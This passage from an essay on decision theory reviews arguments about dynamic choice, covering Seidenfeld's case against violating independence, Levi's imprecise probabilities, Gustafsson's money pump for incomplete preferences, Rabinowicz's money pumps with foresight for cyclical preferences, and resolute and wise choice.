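Suppose the agent will stick to its plan unless it has a reason to depart from it. Then it can count on carrying out either plan. The plan to gamble gives it a 20 per cent chance of $4,000, and the other plan gives it a 25 per cent chance of $2,800. It prefers the plan to gamble, so only that plan is admissible and the step fails.

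If the agent instead expects to pick at random, it can't count on carrying out either plan, so neither is feasible or admissible. At the start, it can only decide to go in and see what it does.

We could relax the definition and call a plan feasible if the agent *might* carry it out. Starting on either plan then gives the agent the same prospects, a 10 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 12.5 per cent chance of $2,800, so both plans are admissible and the step is valid. But the value of a plan then depends on what else is available. If we remove the gamble, starting on the plan to take the money gives a 25 per cent chance of $2,800, which the agent likes less. The agent therefore can't rank plans in an order that stays the same from menu to menu, and the rest of Seidenfeld's proof relies on such an order.

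Seidenfeld replied in 2000 that Rabinowicz had neglected the assumption of stable preferences, and Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, tried to clarify that assumption. If the assumption means only that the agent ranks any two lotteries the same way at every date, our agent satisfies it, since it always prefers $3,000 to the gamble and the 20 per cent chance to the 25 per cent chance. A stronger version would require the agent to be indifferent now between plans that differ only in a choice it will be indifferent about later. That would save the proof, but it assumes what McClennen denies.

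### Levi's alternative

Seidenfeld compared agents who violate independence with agents who follow the philosopher Isaac Levi's theory, which allows an agent to have several permissible probabilities for the same event. In Levi's theory, an option is admissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one of those probabilities.

Suppose you think the chance that a bent coin lands heads is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, and you care only about expected winnings. The possible options are a bet on heads, a bet on tails and a sure $45, and a winning bet pays $100. If only one of the bets is available alongside the $45, both options are admissible, because the bet is worth anything from $40 to $60. But if all three are available, the $45 is not admissible, because one of the bets is worth at least $50 whatever the chance of heads.

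No ordering produces these choices, and we can't even work them out by comparing two options at a time. De Bock and de Cooman (2021), in *On a notion of independence proposed by Teddy Seidenfeld*, report that Seidenfeld has long regarded pairwise preferences as too weak to represent this sort of uncertainty. They use a notion of irrelevance between uncertain quantities, which he suggested in an example, to argue for Levi's rule. (This notion concerns evidence and is different from the independence axiom.)

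Levi's agent passes Seidenfeld's test because it calculates expected utility in the usual way under each permissible probability. Two options are equally good if they have the same expected utility under all of these probabilities. Swapping one for the other then doesn't change any plan's expected utility under any of them, so the same plans stay admissible. The heads and tails bets are both admissible but not equally good, so the principle doesn't apply to them.

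Hammond, whose comment on Seidenfeld is *Orderly Decision Theory* (1988), can object to Levi's agent as well as to the one who pays $10. Suppose the agent can either bet on heads immediately or go on to choose between betting on tails and taking the $45. Going on is permissible, because tails may be the best bet. But the $45 is also admissible at the later choice. An agent who treats that choice as a fresh problem may therefore end up with an outcome that was inadmissible when all three options were available, which violates consequentialism.

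### A student who turns down the better-paid job

Incomplete preferences can also lead an agent to an outcome worse than one they gave up. Take the student who prefers the better-paid of two music jobs (A+) to the other (A) but can't compare either with a job in law (B). They have an offer of A+, and if they turn it down, they can then choose between A and B.

If offered all three jobs at once, the student could reasonably take A+ or B, but never A. In the two-step tree, the outcome depends on how they choose.

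| Way of choosing | Possible results | Hammond's premise given up |
|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated, willing to go on because it may lead to B | A+, A or B | Consequentialism |
| Sophisticated, unwilling to risk ending with A | A+ | Consequentialism |
| Resolute | A+ or B | Subtree consistency |
| Never taking anything worse than what one turned down | A+ or B | Subtree consistency |

Backward induction gives the sophisticated student little guidance, because they can't use it to predict which job they will take later. If they go on, they may end up with A when they could have had A+. If they refuse to go on, they avoid that risk but never get the law job, which was acceptable in the single choice.

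The resolute student turns down A+ only when planning to take B, and then carries out that plan. The student with the rule against worse options doesn't need a plan and only has to remember turning down A+. Both refuse A, although they might have taken it in a fresh choice between A and B.

### Gustafsson's money pump

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, argues that it is irrational for the student to turn down A+ at all. Turning down A+ and then taking A is irrational, because the student could have had A+, which they prefer to A. If a sequence of choices is irrational and the student's beliefs and preferences are not, then one of the choices must be irrational. Choosing A over B is not, since the student doesn't prefer B and A+ is no longer available, so the irrational choice must be turning down A+. Whether that choice is rational can't depend on what the student does afterwards,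 so it is irrational even if they go on to take the law job.

From this he gets a rule of precaution. Don't go on to a choice that might leave you with a worse version of what you can have now, unless it might also give you something you prefer. The rule protects the student in the tree above, but it makes a different sequence of offers work against them. The student holds A and knows that these offers will come in order, ending as soon as they accept one:

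1. Keep A, but pay $2.
2. Keep A, but pay $4.
3. Switch to B for free.
4. Switch to B and pay $2.

If they turn down all four, they keep A for free. We assume that they still can't compare the jobs when a few dollars are added or subtracted.

At the last offer the student might accept or refuse, since they can't compare A with B minus $2. At offer 3, going on might leave them with B minus $2 and can't give them anything they prefer to B, so by precaution they would take B. Offer 2 is therefore in effect a choice between A minus $4 and B, which they can't compare, so they might accept. At offer 1, going on might leave them with A minus $4 and can't lead to anything they prefer to A minus $2, so by precaution they pay the $2.

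The student could have kept A by saying no four times, without ever choosing something they liked less than the alternative. They pay under precaution because they treat their own later choices as unpredictable. If they knew they always settled such cases in favour of music, they would turn down every offer and keep A, while if they always favoured law, they would end up with B without paying.

Gustafsson replies that his argument for precaution does not rely on any assumption about what the student expects to do. This also makes the argument hard to accept, because someone who is certain, with good reason, that they will take the law job makes no obvious mistake by turning down A+, even if they later choose differently. Gustafsson recognises that his argument would fail if an agent who expected to follow a tie-breaking rule were then required to follow it. He rejects such a requirement because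 he assumes that only the options still ahead matter at any decision point, which is close to assuming subtree consistency.

The rule against taking anything worse than an option one has turned down violates that assumption, and it blocks the pump. Once the student has refused to pay $2, they can't pay $4 to keep A, and if they have refused a free switch to B, they can't later pay for one. They end up with A or B and lose no money. *There are no coherence theorems*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more generally that the pump for completeness depends on an assumption that is probably false.

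The rule does make the past matter, as Gustafsson's objection about sunk costs suggests, but only for choices that the student's preferences leave open. By contrast, someone who violates independence can avoid paying the $10 only by gambling at a point where they prefer the $3,000. In this respect, incomplete preferences are easier to live with than violations of independence.

But the rule requires the student to remember everything they have turned down, and after enough refusals they may behave much like someone with a complete ranking. The rule also doesn't help in the coin example. It allows the $45, because the $45 is not worse than the bet on heads that the agent turned down. Levi's agent would have to stick to a plan to avoid the $45.

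More recent work defends incomplete preferences in single choices. The usual evidence for them is that a small improvement doesn't settle a comparison, as when a slightly higher salary doesn't make music better than law. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, find that such cases need not be a problem for rational choice, and arguably are one only if the preferences are complete. The student's preferences violate transitivity only if we read "can't compare" as "equally good". This doesn't answer Gustafsson, whose argument is about sequences of choices.

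### Steele's comparison

Katie Steele's *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) compares two theories that weaken expected utility theory. Cumulative prospect theory, a theory of choice under risk, gives up independence, while Levi's theory gives up ordering. Steele rejects Hammond's argument for the axioms but constructs a related one, based on sure losses over time, that she thinks serves his purpose better. Seidenfeld's argument still matters for people who deny that such losses show irrationality, because it distinguishes between the two theories.

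Steele finds that argument more persuasive than its critics did, and thinks the central question is how an agent should model its future choices between options it is indifferent about. Our agent will be indifferent between the gamble and $2,800 when it has to choose. Beforehand, though, it cares which one it will pick, because it prefers a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of $2,800. It therefore can't decide what the tree is worth without predicting a choice that its later preferences don't determine.

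Under Levi's theory, this problem arises from choices between options that the agent can't compare, as the student finds after turning down A+, but never from ties between equally good options. Seidenfeld's case for giving up ordering is therefore strongest if we think that an agent should be able to ignore how it will break a tie, but may have to plan for choices between options it can't compare. Steele considers how someone might still resist Seidenfeld's conclusion.

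## Can foresight stop an agent with cyclical preferences from being exploited?

An ordering must be complete and transitive. Cyclical preferences violate transitivity, and the traditional argument against them is the money pump. By the 1980s, many philosophers thought that an agent who looked ahead could avoid being pumped. McClennen argued in 1990, and Rabinowicz in 1995, that a sophisticated agent would stop trading in time. But in the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found a pump that works on sophisticated agents.

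### Three offers from a dean

In Gustafsson's example, set in 1955, a job candidate holds a contract for a full professorship at $5,000 (x). The candidate prefers an assistant professorship at $6,000 (y) to x because it pays a lot more. They prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 (z) to y because it is more prestigious and pays only slightly less, and they prefer x to z for the same reason.

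The dean offers to swap x for y, then y for z, then z for x, and charges a small amount e, say $20, for each swap. The candidate prefers y − e to x, z − 2e to y − e, and x − 3e to z − 2e. If they judge each offer on its own, they accept all three and end up with x − 3e, their original contract minus $60.

This counts against the candidate's preferences only if the candidate knows as much as the dean, since anyone can lose money through ignorance. So suppose the candidate knows all the offers in advance, and knows that the dean will stop after the first refusal.

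At the last offer, they would swap z − 2e for x − 3e. Accepting the second offer therefore leads to x − 3e, while refusing it leaves them with y − e. They prefer y − e, because x − 3e is worse than x and y − e is better than x, so they would refuse. Accepting the first offer therefore leads to y − e. The sophisticated candidate prefers this to x, the job they started with, so they trade once and then stop.

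The same reasoning protects them in longer money pumps of this kind. They can predict what they will end up with if they make the first trade, and they make it only if they prefer that to what they already have.

### A dean who repeats the offer

In *Money Pump with Foresight*, Rabinowicz (2000) changes one feature of this pump. If the candidate refuses an offer, the dean repeats it at the next stage, so the final result after three stages depends only on how many times the candidate trades.

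| Number of trades | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | x |
| 1 | y − e |
| 2 | z − 2e |
| 3 | x − 3e |

The candidate prefers each result to the one above it, but prefers x to x − 3e.

At the third stage they accept whatever the dean offers, because one more trade moves them down a row and no more offers will follow. At the second stage they know they will trade at the third. Accepting therefore leads to three trades rather than two if they have already traded once, and to two rather than one if they haven't. They accept in both cases. At the first stage, accepting leads to x − 3e and refusing leads to z − 2e. They prefer x − 3e, so they trade at all three stages and pay $60 for the contract they started with.

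The agent foresees this and would rather refuse all three offers and keep x. But they also know that they would accept the last two offers, so refusing the first wouldn't let them keep x.

Rabinowicz extends the result to any number of stages. Suppose the candidate has made k trades so far and will trade at each of the m stages still to come. Trading now leads to k + m + 1 trades in all, and refusing leads to k + m. The candidate prefers the next contract in the cycle even after making one more payment, so they trade now too. Since they trade at the last stage, they also trade at every earlier stage. With 300 stages, they would go round the cycle 100 times and pay $6,000 for a job with a salary of $5,000.

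The proof assumes that paying another $20 never reverses a preference, however much the candidate has already paid. Hammond objects that people will pay less for each swap as they get poorer. That is a reasonable objection to a pump with many rounds, but one round is enough to leave the candidate worse off.

### Can you trust yourself after a mistake?

One objection to backward induction is that it assumes agents will choose rationally even after they have chosen irrationally. This objection is also relevant to money pumps, because an agent who has just chosen irrationally has some reason to doubt that their next choice will be rational.

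Rabinowicz replied that this doesn't matter in the standard pump, because only the last offer comes after an irrational move, and by then there are no later choices to predict. In longer pumps, he thought, an agent who starts out confident could dismiss a few lapses as isolated mistakes. He added in a footnote that these remarks also apply to the pump with repeated offers.

In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (2014), Dougherty calls this a slip. By backward induction, it is irrational to refuse the first of the repeated offers, and an agent who refuses it still has two stages to go. Appealing to isolated mistakes helps only with agents who firmly believe in their own rationality.

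Gustafsson shows how such doubts could stop the pump. Suppose the candidate expects that if they accepted the first offer, they would foolishly refuse the next two and end up with y − e. They also expect that if they refused it, they would choose sensibly, trade twice and end up with z − 2e. They prefer z − 2e, so they refuse the first offer and never complete the cycle. Their expectations are consistent, because accepting the first offer would now be irrational, and they expect to be foolish only after an irrational move.

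Dougherty avoids backward induction. Suppose someone has one pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and prefers strawberry to vanilla, chocolate to strawberry and vanilla to chocolate. A seller offers to swap their vanilla for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla, for a small fee. Each swap improves the person's collection whether or not they accept the other two, so they accept all three and end up with the same three pints and less money. But as Dougherty acknowledges, this works only if the person's preferences between flavours don't depend on what they already have, and if accepting one swap doesn't influence their later choices.

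### Paying to be left alone

A tree in Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, keeps backward induction but needs much less trust. The candidate holds x and knows that the dean will make these offers in order, ending as soon as they accept one:

1. Keep x, but pay e.
2. Swap x for z for free.
3. Swap x for y for free.

If they refuse all three offers, they keep x for free. But at offer 3 they would take y, which they prefer to x, so refusing offer 2 would lead to y. They prefer z to y, so they would take z at offer 2, even though they like it less than the x they hold. Refusing offer 1 would therefore lead to z. They prefer x − e to z, so they accept offer 1 and pay $20 to keep a contract they already have.

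Every move that backward induction recommends here ends the series, so we can defend the solution without assuming anything about how the candidate behaves after an irrational choice. Suppose that refusing offer 1 is rational. The candidate then reaches offer 2 still rational and still trusting their own rationality. If refusing offer 2 were rational too, they would reach offer 3 in the same state and take y. But they can foresee this at offer 2, and they prefer z to y, so refusing offer 2 is irrational. They would therefore take z. Knowing that, they can't rationally refuse offer 1, because they prefer x − e to z.

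The same proof fails for the repeated offers. To show that refusing the first offer is irrational, we need to know that accepting it would lead to x − 3e. But if accepting were the irrational move, the candidate might do anything afterwards.

The price can also be much higher than $20. Suppose the dean would open by offering x for just over $1 million and lower the price by one cent with each new offer, ending with y for four cents, x for three cents, z for two cents and y for one cent. If a one-cent difference never reverses a preference, the candidate accepts the opening offer.

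Rabinowicz (2001), in *A centipede for intransitive preferrers*, had already found a tree that avoids the objection in the same way, but its agent only passes up a free gain. He thought then that an exploiter couldn't take money from an agent without relying on the stronger kind of trust, and the 2020 tree showed that he was wrong.

Elga and Gustafsson have since relied on this defence in their argument about bets with unknown odds, although this is not independent support, since Gustafsson is an author of both papers. Other objectors accept that backward induction leads to paying, but look for a different way to choose. One proposal is self-regulation, which means avoiding, where possible, any move that could rationally lead to a result you would never pick from the whole menu. Nobody would pick x − e when x is on the menu, so a self-regulating candidate refuses offer 1.

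Gustafsson replies that the proof still applies to this candidate, who will take z if they refuse. He also describes a pump in which self-regulation doesn't help. The candidate holds a lottery with equal chances of x, y and z. They can pay $20 now to be left alone. Otherwise, once they know which contract they have won, the dean will offer them the next one in the cycle for $40. They would accept, so refusing to pay now would in effect leave them with the same lottery and $40 less. They therefore pay the $20. They would not have picked either result from the whole menu, because keeping the lottery for free is better than both, so self-regulation gives them no reason to avoid one rather than the other.

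### Does a sure loss prove irrationality?

Rabinowicz argued in 2000 that even if foresight doesn't protect the candidate, it doesn't follow that their preferences are irrational. His joint paper with Gustafsson leaves the question open. He thinks we should judge an attitude by its grounds as well as its effects, and that cyclical preferences can have good grounds.

One of his examples has three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments, each with a red, a blue and a green ball. Suppose you can't see small differences in shade. Box y has a nicer blue than box x, and you can't tell their reds or greens apart. Likewise, z is noticeably nicer than y only in its green, and x is noticeably nicer than z only in its red. If you always prefer a box that is nicer in one colour and looks the same in the others, your preferences form a cycle.

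To show that well-grounded attitudes can lead to a sure loss, Rabinowicz compares the agent with a bettor who distrusts their own future beliefs. Suppose you think there is a 20 per cent chance that someone will brainwash you into giving a horse only a 50 per cent chance of winning. You think now that if this happens, the horse's chance will really be 75 per cent. A bookmaker offers you three deals:

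- You pay $1, and get $5 if the brainwashing happens.
- You pay $15, and get $20 if the horse wins. If there is no brainwashing, you get your $15 back.
- After any brainwashing, the bookmaker pays you $10, and you pay $20 if the horse wins.

Each deal is fair by your beliefs at the time. If there is no brainwashing, you lose $1. If there is, you gain $4 on the first deal but lose $5 by paying $15 for a bet and giving it up for $10, so you again lose $1 overall.

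You can foresee this, but a persistent bookmaker will offer the third deal whatever you did about the first two. You also know that you will accept it after the brainwashing, so refusing the earlier deals gains you nothing. If the bookmaker adds a few cents to each deal, you will accept all three. Yet it is reasonable to distrust beliefs that come from brainwashing.

Rabinowicz recognises that one could resist this comparison, because the bettor expects their thinking to get worse, whereas the candidate expects their preferences to stay the same. So he adds that we should judge the rationality of each decision by the beliefs and values the agent has when making it, and that a series of rational decisions can still add up to a loss.

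A family that shares its property but lets each member trade alone can be exploited. Suppose the family owns x. The wife ranks y first, x second and z last, while her husband would rather have z than y. A trader can charge the wife to swap x for y, the husband to swap y for z, and the wife to swap z for x. The family has then paid to get x back, although neither spouse has cyclical preferences or makes a mistake. Rabinowicz thinks a person's decisions at different times can be related in the same way, and that coordinating them is desirable but not required by rationality.

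The comparison shows that a loss need not come from a bad decision, but it does less to defend cyclical preferences. The family loses money because two people disagree, and the bettor loses money because of the brainwashing. The candidate holds all three preferences at once, and nothing else explains the loss. Gustafsson makes a similar point against the objection that the candidate never had a way to secure x for free. He agrees that paying at offer 1 seems rational given the candidate's preferences, but he criticizes the preferences themselves because they are why the candidate can't count on refusing the later offers.

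In a later essay, Rabinowicz describes the conclusion of such arguments as conditional: if you want to be able to make your decisions separately, you had better satisfy the axioms. Someone willing to coordinate their decisions could therefore ignore this advice.

### Resolute choice and wise choice

McClennen thinks the losses of sophisticated agents show that we should be resolute instead. A resolute candidate facing the repeated offers looks at all four possible results and picks one, perhaps z − 2e. They then trade twice and refuse the third offer, although they would normally prefer x − 3e to z − 2e. They would never plan to end up with x − 3e, because they could have x. They can plan this way only if they can choose from the whole menu despite the cycle. Rabinowicz calls a cycle "vicious" if nothing on the menu is worth choosing, and in that case the candidate has no plan to follow.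 McClennen avoids the problem by requiring that at least one option always be acceptable.

The candidate's refusal of the last trade still needs explaining. Gustafsson distinguishes six accounts of how resolute agents keep to their plans, but rejects them all as answers to the money pump.

| How the agent keeps to the plan | Gustafsson's reply |
|---|---|
| It acts against its present preference | Its preferences already cover everything it cares about, so this is irrational |
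| Adopting the plan changes its preferences | If it has to give up the cycle to escape, the cycle was at fault |
| Adopting the plan makes it unable to deviate | People can still deviate from their plans, and a way of binding oneself would be an extra option in the tree |
| It has a second-order preference for being steadfast | This should already be part of its overall preferences |
| It treats keeping to the plan as part of the outcome | Having made a plan is no reason to follow it once the reasons for making it are gone |
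| It keeps to the plan unless it prefers to deviate | It does prefer to deviate in the 2020 tree, so it still pays |

According to McClennen's 1990 account, plans change an agent's preferences. He later wrote that the best account would probably combine this idea with lost options and second-order preferences, but that he had not worked one out to his satisfaction. Gustafsson's reply to the 1990 account is a convincing defence of transitivity, but he concedes that the agent keeps its money.

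The case for acting against one's present preference is harder to dismiss. The philosopher David Gauthier proposed keeping a resolution whenever doing so leaves you better off than if you had never made it. A candidate who has resolved to refuse all three offers in the 2020 tree can reason this way at offer 3. Refusing leaves them with x, whereas without the resolution they would have paid at the start and ended up with x − e.

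*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) objects to using Gauthier's proposal against temptation. Someone who planned to watch one episode of a TV show, and now prefers to watch two, no longer has the preferences that made stopping at one best. This objection doesn't apply to the candidate, whose preferences never change. Gustafsson's objection does apply, because by offer 3 the candidate is choosing between x and y, no longer between x and x − e, and prefers y. He again assumes that only the options still ahead matter, whereas a resolute agent thinks that the earlier comparison still counts. The LessWrong post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* also questions his assumption.

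Rabinowicz treats resoluteness as an ability. People have it to different degrees, usually more over short periods than long ones, and can improve it with practice. Whether you can control your later choices affects what you should do now, but he doesn't think lacking this control makes you irrational.

His compromise, which he calls wise choice, is to consider every plan but count as feasible only those you expect to carry out if you adopt them. You then pick the feasible plan with the best result. Unlike a sophisticated agent, a wise one allows that adopting a plan may affect what they do later, and doesn't have to assume that their later choices will be rational.

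In the 2020 tree, a wise candidate who is confident of refusing all three offers can plan to keep x for free. A candidate who knows they would give in at offer 2 can only end up with x − e or z, and pays the $20. On Rabinowicz's view, both candidates can be rational.
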